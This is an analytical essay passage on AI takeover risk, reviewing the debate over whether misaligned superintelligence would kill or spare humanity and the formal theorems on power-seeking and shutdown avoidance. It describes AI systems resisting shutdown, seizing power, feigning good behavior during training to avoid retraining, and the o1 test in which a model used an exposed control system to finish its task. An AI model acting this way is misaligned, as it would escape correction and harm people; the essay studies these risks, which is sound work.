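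Yudkowsky also points out that his story assumes at least one superintelligence would take all the sunlight rather than stop at a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Like Bensinger's argument about reckless companies, this argument requires only one ambitious AI, provided that earlier AIs and the people using them fail to stop it.

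*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training for hard problems already produces AIs that "go hard". Its example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve secret text, but a bug had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training can make a model tenacious, but weaker evidence that a model would want more than its task requires, since o1 used its access to finish its assigned task.

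In the essay, Yudkowsky also replies to Thorstad's observation that most people don't want to rule the world. He writes of an unambitious friend that "nobody has actually offered him the universe", so we can't conclude much from the friend never having asked for it. This weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion. Many people offered the universe would presumably want to do something with it, but fewer would want to kill everyone first.

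### Whether a little concern would be enough

A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay accepted that superintelligences won't spare us any sunlight *if they don't care about us*. Christiano disputes that this condition is likely to hold. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares's 2023 post about indifferent AIs, he guesses that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing people.

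Most of what an AI would give up by sparing humans is time. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate well before anyone enclosed the Sun, and that keeping the planet livable might slow an AI down by about a month. He also thinks an advanced civilization could protect itself against humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference about humans would decide whether the AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or on honoring gods they don't really believe in.

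Christiano thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%. He says AIs at war with each other might kill people because they need every advantage, even a few days' head start. A weak AI might find killing people easier than controlling them. And some AIs might have preferences that conflict with our survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a data center. He thinks each of these is more likely to kill us than complete indifference.

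In reply, Soares conceded that it is "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of us, much as people who love nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He also finds it plausible that an AI would record our brains and sell the recordings to aliens. He wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer".

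That is hard to reconcile with the book's title unless these futures count as death. Soares mostly counts them as death. He says every continuation of humanity he finds plausible involves something he would squarely call death. He also says he hasn't thought about the question much, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. One commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed.

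In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He connects these estimates to the debate about the book, agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive at all to keep us alive. But he puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive at about 85%, and he thinks sparing us would probably use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

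Greenblatt gives a small motive roughly an 80% chance of being enough for AIs to spare us. It might fail if the AIs were very impatient, were racing each other, or never got around to such a minor priority. After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds about 5% for killing during the takeover and 4% for AIs that want people dead. He emphasizes that these are guesses. But anyone who is 99% sure that everyone dies must be at least 99% sure that AIs will have no sufficient motive to spare us.

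Even an AI that doesn't care about us might keep us alive to trade with others who want us to survive. Greenblatt and Christiano both mention this possibility. The others could be aliens, or civilizations with which the AI can't communicate but whose reasoning it can predict. Soares accepts that alien buyers are possible but is unconvinced by the more exotic versions. Any buyers may also not want what we want. A commenter on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observed that some might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage to a living one.

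### A share or a price

The most useful criticism of Greenblatt's argument is about what it means to care "a little". In the same discussion, someone explained that a person who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly prefers our survival might not set aside a small share of its resources for us.

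Whether an AI would spare us depends heavily on how it weighs our lives against resources. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, so the reader thought it would slow its expansion to spare us. But a galaxy can contain a hundred billion stars, and eight million is less than a ten-thousandth of that. If the delay lost it even one such galaxy, the AI would score higher by killing everyone. If it could reach ten billion such galaxies, even a billionth of its resources would be ten galaxies, far more than it would give up to spare us.

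Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would make the opposite choice because it reserves a billionth of its resources for us, however much it has. He argues that people often care in this way, since even those who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. His critic answers that people would refuse the galaxy because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that superintelligences are unlikely to share this flaw.

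That explanation seems incomplete. Someone who refuses to kill a stranger for a billion dollars may understand how much money that is, but object to killing for any amount. An AI might or might not have such an objection, depending on how training shapes it. A participant in a 2024 LessWrong discussion of whether AIs would be slightly "nice" also thought the answer depends on how misalignment arises. In their view, an AI misaligned by commercial pressure may well value human welfare alongside other things, but one with completely alien values won't.

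Yudkowsky and Soares give their main answer in the supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They argue that caring about us in the right way is a narrow target. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could also hold us forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences would probably distort this one too, leading it to edit the people it preserved.

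This is a strong argument against expecting a *good* future, but a weaker one for extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their examples as illustrations, not predictions, but in several of them people go on living, sometimes comfortably. Many more outcomes leave somebody alive than let humanity flourish, so an AI that fails to bring about flourishing could still leave survivors. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, is more hopeful about how well those survivors would live. It argues that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity at all has no reason to do it badly, within whatever resources it allots.

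None of this would save us from an AI that killed people to win. Some of Greenblatt's readers considered this the most likely route to extinction. They argued that an AI only somewhat smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and could remove these threats with an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing many people early might provoke a stronger response. Others answered that coup leaders usually need people to rule over, while an AI doesn't.

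The dispute over whether an AI would spare us also has little bearing on the catastrophic pursuit claim. An AI that took control of everything and kept us in a well-run habitat would still have permanently disempowered humanity. If a billionth of its concern were for us, that might be enough for it to keep us alive afterwards, but it would probably have to care a good deal more about people, or about how it treats them, to refrain from taking over.

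### What reviewers disputed

Few reviewers concentrated on the sparing step. Kraus mainly doubts that alignment is as hard as the book claims, that a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and that the world will change so little before superintelligence arrives. He also questions whether a superintelligence would want to disempower humanity, pointing out that AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, run tests and make changes. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with the book's thesis but would add "probably" before "dies".

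In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, recommends the book to general readers but thinks it fails to justify its thesis. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that by the time anyone builds it, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AIs, including ones that visibly misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this won't change the outcome, and Shlegeris says the book contains almost no argument for that.

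The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book, and when Bensinger responded, MacAskill answered in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, perhaps between 1% and 40%, and asked how anyone could be so confident that all the safety work people might do will be insufficient.

In a conversation quoted in the same comments, Bensinger told Shlegeris that he cared far more about agreement on practical questions, such as whether governments should get involved and whether a halt might be needed, than about whether the risk is 20% to 50% or much higher. Shlegeris answered that the book emphasized a much stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that. Bensinger agreed that they could, but wanted them to emphasize the points of agreement a lot more. His priorities are reasonable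 for someone trying to change policy, but they support the book's recommendations, most of which a reader could accept without believing that nearly every superintelligence would kill us.

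## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Yudkowsky relied on intuition to judge which strategies meet his 90% threshold for convergence. Several researchers have tried to prove such claims by describing simple imaginary worlds and working out which goals would lead an agent to seek power in them.

Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made an early attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), which Thorstad summarizes in his 2024 working paper. In their model, a superintelligence manages a universe divided into separate regions. It assigns a value to the state of each region and distributes its resources to maximize the total. Such an AI loses nothing by draining a region whose state it is indifferent to, and it has an incentive to drain any region whose resources would produce more value elsewhere.

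If we live in a region that the AI is indifferent to, and our resources are useful anywhere else, the AI will take them. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about an AI that doesn't care about us. The claim is drastic but conditional, since an AI that valued the state of our region enough would leave our resources where they are. Thorstad accepts that a result like this might establish catastrophic pursuit if its premises were true, but the result would depend on an assumption about what the AI values, and instrumental convergence would contribute little.

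### Counting goals

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, published 2021). They concern what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goal, and they don't assume that the agent is indifferent to people.

Their worlds are Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each world has a finite number of states. The agent picks an action in its current state, and the action moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number for how much the agent values being there. Later rewards count for less, depending on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gets a total of

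R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy is one that gets the highest possible total.

In the paper's main example, the agent stands at a junction. It can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay for good. The room on the left has one such place, and another that the agent can return to but can't stay in.

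Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state onward, averaged over many reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

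Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. In the room on the right, it can settle in the better of two places. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so its power there is 2/3.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If every reward function in it rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would give the agent the most power. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues count relabellings, which are the ways of swapping a reward function's numbers between states. They say that "most" reward functions favor going right if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favor going right as favor going left. An even split meets this definition, though they also give conditions under which the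 split can't always be even.

The simplest case is an agent that cares only about where it ends up. It can end up in shutdown or in one of N other states, all with different rewards. Each of these N + 1 end states comes first in the same number of rankings, so shutdown comes first in only

1/(N + 1)

of them. With two other end states, that is a third of the rankings. With nine, it is 10%, so avoiding shutdown just meets Yudkowsky's threshold. With 99, it is 1%.

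The same arithmetic applies to every other end state. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot could idle forever in the middle of a room, but that for most reward functions it won't end up there either. Shutdown differs because the agent can't leave it. The robot can cross the middle of the room on its way to somewhere better, but it has to avoid shutdown to keep any other end state available.

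In worlds like these, the theorems support both the usefulness claim and the overall-incentive claim about avoiding shutdown. But resisting shutdown has few downsides in the examples, because the agent only has to walk in another direction and nobody chases it or punishes it for trying.

Turner and colleagues show that even an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In their example, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going north is optimal only a third of the time. They also write that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. An argument for catastrophe needs something like this conjecture.

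### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad objects that the theorems concern shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires a claim about disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why we couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower us, but not why it would try. Power in Turner's sense means being in a good position to achieve your goals, and an AI could want that in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

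The best reply is that an AI that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to remove humans' ability to shut it down. Bensinger makes this sort of argument about threats. It is reasonable for an AI that could easily overpower us, but it isn't part of the theorems. Keeping options open might even favor leaving people alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would leave it with fewer options. Thorstad cites a similar point from Gallow, that disempowering humans would leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with. An AI might gain far more options by taking our resources than it would lose by disempowering us, but the theorems don't show which effect is larger.

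Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it harms nobody. If the agent can choose from nine ordinary end states and 91 states in Dreamland, its favorite is in Dreamland in 91% of rankings. The reasoning that led us to expect AIs to avoid shutdown would then also lead us to expect most of them to enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make AI safe.

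Thorstad sympathizes with the natural reply that an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are almost identical and value them about equally, but this reply also undermines the original count. The 99 alternatives to shutdown might also be slight variations on a single outcome. If the agent valued them all equally, shutdown would come first in half of the rankings instead of 1%.

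Someone who expects catastrophe could answer that an AI with goals in the outside world would care about differences there, not about how many sheep it had counted. They could add that Dreamland is safe only because nothing outside can disturb it. As Bensinger argued, a real AI that cared only about its own mind would still worry about its hardware. Both answers are plausible, but they depend more on what the AI wants and what might threaten it than on the count of states.

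Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will act by relabelling its values. Suppose an agent at the junction values shutdown at 3, each place in the left room at 2 and each place in the right room at 1. It will shut itself down. It would go right if we swapped the 3 with one of the 1s, but an agent acts on the values it actually has. The count is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

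Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have valued them the other way round. Adding the options of blackmailing and murdering her doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, even though helping her comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options.

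This objection matters most for claims of near-certainty, because 1/(N + 1) is the probability that the agent prefers shutdown only if every ranking is equally likely. Suppose there are 99 other end states, and training makes each ranking with shutdown first 1,000 times as likely as any other ranking. The chance that the agent prefers shutdown rises from 1% to about 91%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems don't model training, though Thorstad's upbringing may be a poor guide to what training does to an AI.

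In the working paper, Thorstad also objects that the models have a "wise fool problem", because the AI in them is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who can reply that a superintelligence would understand those reasons and not be moved by them.

### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that learn

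*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal policies, which real AI systems rarely find in complicated worlds. It covers decision-making procedures with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. Suppose Pac-Man can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For every setting that leads him to die, two relabelled settings lead him to survive, because you can swap the value of death with that of either fruit. So at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. In general, if every setting that leads to one result has n relabelled versions that lead to another, and these are all distinct, at least n times as many settings lead to the second result as to the first. The 2021 paper had left open whether more symmetries of this kind would guarantee a stronger tendency to seek power.

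Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure "retargetable" if relabelling its settings can redirect it in this way. The condition is broad enough to include a procedure that ignores its settings and picks an end state at random, though one that always makes the same move may not qualify. Picking at random usually keeps Pac-Man alive because he survives in most of the end states, but it would be odd to call that a desire for power. The broader theorem therefore covers more systems, but we learn less from it about what they are trying to do.

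Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for collecting items will get it out. A better algorithm can be redirected by changing those rewards. If it stays in the first room because the reward for the key there is higher than the reward for a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards makes it fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to train agents that seek power over the world.

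Useful training methods probably do have to work for many different goals. But a method that can give an AI almost any goal could also give it a safe one, if developers knew how to specify it. We should expect takeover under most settings of such a method only if we also think that most of the goals developers might choose are best served by power over people.

By 2022, Turner had also come to doubt that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. A footnote in the paper with Tadepalli cites Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, which argues that rewards change a network during training without ensuring that it pursues reward afterwards. On this view, a theorem about reward functions applies to trained agents only if different rewards reliably produce different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli think this happens but call it speculation. They also say their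 results are not worrying if the AI is aligned with human interests. For example, we would want a robot mapmaker to keep itself running.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closest to answering Thorstad's objection about relabelling. They accept that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals, so they consider only goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end would have produced identical behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

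Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it saw in training. They can swap the rewards of the new states in any way, and the resulting goal will still fit the agent's training.

Shutdown also has a disadvantage in their model, because the agent gets its reward only once, whereas it can return to some other states again and again. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, which is better than a single reward of 5 for shutting down. So if a goal does favor shutdown, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any state that the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping those two rewards then produces a goal that favors carrying on. With n such states, there are n swaps for each goal that favors shutdown, so at least

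n/(n + 1)

of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. If n is 99, that is 99%.

A high-confidence argument needs a high probability, but this number is a share of goals. Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that training picks uniformly at random among the goals that fit. Under that assumption, nothing the agent learned about familiar states affects how it values new ones. The agent in CoinRun, however, had learned the wrong goal and pursued it in the new levels much as it had in the old ones. An AI that had accepted shutdown throughout its training might likewise keep accepting it, though whether it would is an empirical question.

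The theorem also assumes that no state has a negative reward. If every state except shutdown had a negative reward, the agent might prefer shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and call for further work on how likely they are to hold.

### How much follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence, called Sia, might have random desires and asks what we could then predict. In an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow predicted very little from Bostrom's list. The finished version gives each way the world might turn out a random number for how much Sia would like it. An option counts as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. That is a very low standard, since with ten options a probability of 11% would be enough.

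Sia won't always want the things on Bostrom's list. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself smarter or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. In a one-off choice between two options with different consequences, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. So no single option on a longer list can be her best more than half the time, because it would have to beat all the others.

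This result is compatible with Turner and colleagues' because Gallow's even odds apply to a comparison between two options, whereas Turner and colleagues compare one option with a large group. Suppose Sia has to choose between shutdown and 99 other outcomes. She prefers shutdown to any particular one of them half the time, but prefers it to all 99 only 1% of the time.

Gallow finds that Sia, a hypothetical agent, is biased in three ways even when her desires are random. She will tend to leave less up to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that give her more choices later. None of these is a bias toward gaining power, resources or technology, and Gallow concludes that they "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is likely.

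The bias against chance can be small. A gamble mixes outcomes that Sia likes with outcomes she doesn't, so it is less likely than a certain outcome to be her favorite. Suppose she has three options: one certain outcome and two 50/50 gambles between other outcomes. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she will choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

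The biases can also conflict. Replying to a reader of the draft, Gallow explained that an action that opens up more choices starts more of the plans that Sia might prefer, but also makes the future less predictable. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in the reader's example. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the bias toward keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

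Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would seek resources more readily than we do because getting them would have smaller downsides for it. Dung makes a similar assumption about taking over. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is right about harm to people, which is a downside only for an agent that minds it. It is less convincing about time and energy, since a more capable AI could presumably do the same job with less of both.

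Gallow's random desires may also understate convergence for the goals that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one, because Gallow picks how much she values each world independently. An AI that wanted more of something would value similar worlds similarly, and extra resources would help it much more reliably than they help Sia. Random desires could instead overstate convergence for real goals if training produced some concern for people.

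### When power can be ranked

Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some new ones.

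If one position gives an agent every option another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the extra options let the agent do a little better whatever its goals are, it is practically certain to prefer that position. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this stronger condition. Survival usually does too, since a living agent can get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent that gains from a more powerful position will also accept some risk to reach it, though perhaps only a tiny one.

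Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of an outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/6.

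If the agent likes three of the four outcomes and wants to avoid the other, the first position guarantees a good result, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. If it wants just one of the four, the first position gives it a 1/3 chance and the second gives it 1/2. We can't predict which position it would choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

The ranking of positions becomes clear at the highest levels of power. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, no position can be better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and almost absolute power is almost as good. This is why Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents like the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

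Even so, an agent might not seek absolute power if its prospects were already very good, or if the attempt had serious downsides. Tarsney doesn't calculate how often random agents would seek power when the attempt might fail and leave them much worse off, and he calls this the most interesting question for later work. He rightly remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about", though that is far below 99%.

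Tarsney also excludes agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If an agent's aversion could be arbitrarily strong, we couldn't be certain that it would choose more power, even when power would help with everything else it wanted.

One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has disempowered anyone. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect between humans and a superintelligence. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and says they may discourage power-seeking or make it harmless.

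The table gives the strongest claim that each result supports if its assumptions hold.

| Result | Main assumptions | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The AI values separate regions and maximizes their total value | Conditional: an AI indifferent to our region would take any resources it could use better elsewhere |
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal agents, finite worlds with suitable symmetries, every relabelling counted equally | Overall incentive to avoid shutdown and keep options open, for most relabellings |
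| Turner and Tadepalli | Any decision procedure that relabelling can redirect | At least n times as many settings lead to the larger group of outcomes |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent learns a random goal that fits its training, and the new situation shares no reachable states with training | Pursuit of shutdown avoidance, with a probability of at least n/(n + 1) |
| Gallow | Ideally rational agents with independent random desires | Weak overall incentives to reduce chance, keep present desires and have more choices later |
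| Tarsney | Expected-utility maximizers with random goals and no aversion to seeking power | Overall incentive to choose the more powerful of two positions when power can rank them, most predictive near absolute power |

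## Whether training produces the goals the argument needs

A convergence claim that covers only AIs with dangerous goals can support near-certainty about catastrophe only if training gives nearly every capable AI such goals.

The best-supported predictions of takeover, such as Yudkowsky's about the paperclip maximizer, concern an AI whose goals have three features:

- They reach far into the future. An AI that wants only to finish today's task has little use for a plan that takes years to pay off.
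- They are open-ended, so more resources always help.
- They give human survival, or people's control over their own future, too little weight to outweigh what the AI could gain by taking over.

An AI can have two of these features and lack the third. The furniture AI might want the highest possible profit this quarter and not care about people or about anything after the quarter ends. It might care just as little about people and plan decades ahead, but want only one modest factory. Or it might want to furnish the whole galaxy, but never at people's expense. Its owners intended none of these goals, so it would be misaligned in every case, but the prediction of takeover would fit it poorly.

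### Goals that training leaves uncorrected

In items 16 to 22 of his list, Yudkowsky explains why he expects training to go wrong. He first compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but did not make that their goal. In his view, developers have no general way to check which goal a system has learned. He argues that even a goal that matched the training signal perfectly would be about the signal rather than the world. For instance, he says nobody knows a rule for a webcam's picture that, if satisfied, would guarantee the safety of everyone outside the picture.

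The most important argument, in item 21, is that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to good behavior in training. So training pushes very different systems toward the same accurate picture of the world but leaves their goals free to vary. In item 22, Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes that abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does.

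He also expects the failure to come late. Human behavior separated from reproduction only thousands of years after farming began, when technology advanced quickly. An AI's goals might likewise look fine until its abilities grow quickly.

Item 21 is a good reason not to expect smarter AIs to have better goals automatically. But it shows only that training leaves room for many goals, not that those goals will be far-reaching, open-ended and indifferent to human life. The human case is also less bleak than it first looks, because most parents love their children. A designer who had hoped for that love would have partly succeeded, which may be enough by Yudkowsky's own standard, since he counts any survivors as success. He could answer that people have had modern technology only briefly, and that nobody knows how much of this love would survive in a mind able to redesign itself.

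Evolution is also a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts out knowing nothing about how often an event occurs, gives the chance that it will happen next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

after it has happened s times in n trials. After one time in one trial, that is 2/3. Yudkowsky does not rely on evolution alone, since he thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. He also complains that critics dismiss the only known case in which an optimization process produced general intelligence. The case deserves some weight, though Kraus's point that engineers, unlike evolution, can test and change their work applies here too.

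### Counting the goals that fit

Pessimists often add an argument that counts the goals a trained system might have ended up with, rather than plans, as Bensinger did, or reward functions, as in the power-seeking theorems. An AI that wanted to help people would behave well in training. So would an AI that wanted staples, if it understood that its developers would retrain it for misbehaving. The helpful goal has few variants, but staples could be replaced with paperclips, clocks or almost anything else. If all these goals fit the training equally well, the argument goes, an AI that behaves well probably has one of the many unhelpful goals.

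In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that this reasoning would also lead us to expect neural networks to fail at ordinary tasks. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in a set of training photographs, and you show it 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs. All of them are consistent with perfect performance in training, but only one is entirely right. If each were equally likely, the network would get about 500 photographs right, no better than chance. Real networks do far better, so training must strongly favor some possibilities over others.

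A defender of counting can reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, and a simple rule may correspond to far more settings of those numbers than a complicated one does. If so, we should expect good performance on new photographs. The defender could then argue that wanting staples is simpler than wanting what humans want. Perhaps it is, but an AI that wants staples also has to work out that it should behave well for now, and "do what the developers mean" may be a fairly simple goal for a system that already understands people. Without an estimate of how strongly training favors each goal, the revised count doesn't yield a probability, let alone one of 99%.

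The new photographs also come from the same kind of source as the old ones. The agent in CoinRun reliably got the coin until researchers moved it. Pessimists worry about a situation unlike anything in training, in which an AI can really take over, and success with photographs is weak evidence about what an AI would do then. Belrose and Pope gave a good reason to reject equal counting, but not to expect that an AI in such a situation would still pursue the goals it seemed to have in training.

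Some defenders use the counting argument only to assign the burden of proof. They think that if safe goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, anyone who expects AI to be fine should have to explain why. It is reasonable to ask optimists for their reasons, but calling the fraction tiny assumes that goals are open-ended unless somebody limits them. An AI with the goal "Finish this spreadsheet by Friday in the usual way" would be unlikely to threaten anyone, even though that goal doesn't describe human values.

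### How badly goals go wrong

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment, but doubts that it will produce the severe kinds, catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping, that could make an AI willing to disempower humanity.

Goals can go wrong when developers reward the wrong thing, as they did with the boat-racing program. Stuart Russell imagines the same failure in a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumors to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that this story makes sense only if the system receives its goal as a bare formula and has a very primitive grasp of what people meant. He asked GPT-4o, which was not the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein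 and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

Goals can also go wrong when the reward is right, as with the program that kept collecting shields. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, came to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks such errors will become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He adds that no known example comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple programs.

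The usual answer is that understanding human values is different from holding them, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well without being honest. If Yudkowsky is right that training corrects beliefs but not goals, we should expect an AI to understand morality very well whatever its goals, because doing so helps it predict people. Both sides would therefore expect GPT-4o's reply.

Understanding still makes Russell's story much less likely, since the AI in that story misses or ignores something that current models recognize immediately. It also helps developers, because a system that already has the concept of honesty may need only a small change to act on it. Whether training makes that change is an empirical question, and Thorstad's conversation with a chatbot can't settle it. The lack of a catastrophic example can't settle it either, since no system has yet had a realistic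 chance to take over.

### Amodei's objection

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei accepts that AI might take over but denies that training makes this inevitable. He describes a version of the pessimists' argument that does not depend on counting. In this version, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them. The model generalizes from this, coming either to want power for its own sake or to reason about every task in a way that leads it to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task.

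Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to count as proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often tidy stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He objects in particular to the hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal by whatever means work best. According to Amodei, models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing they are first trained on. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

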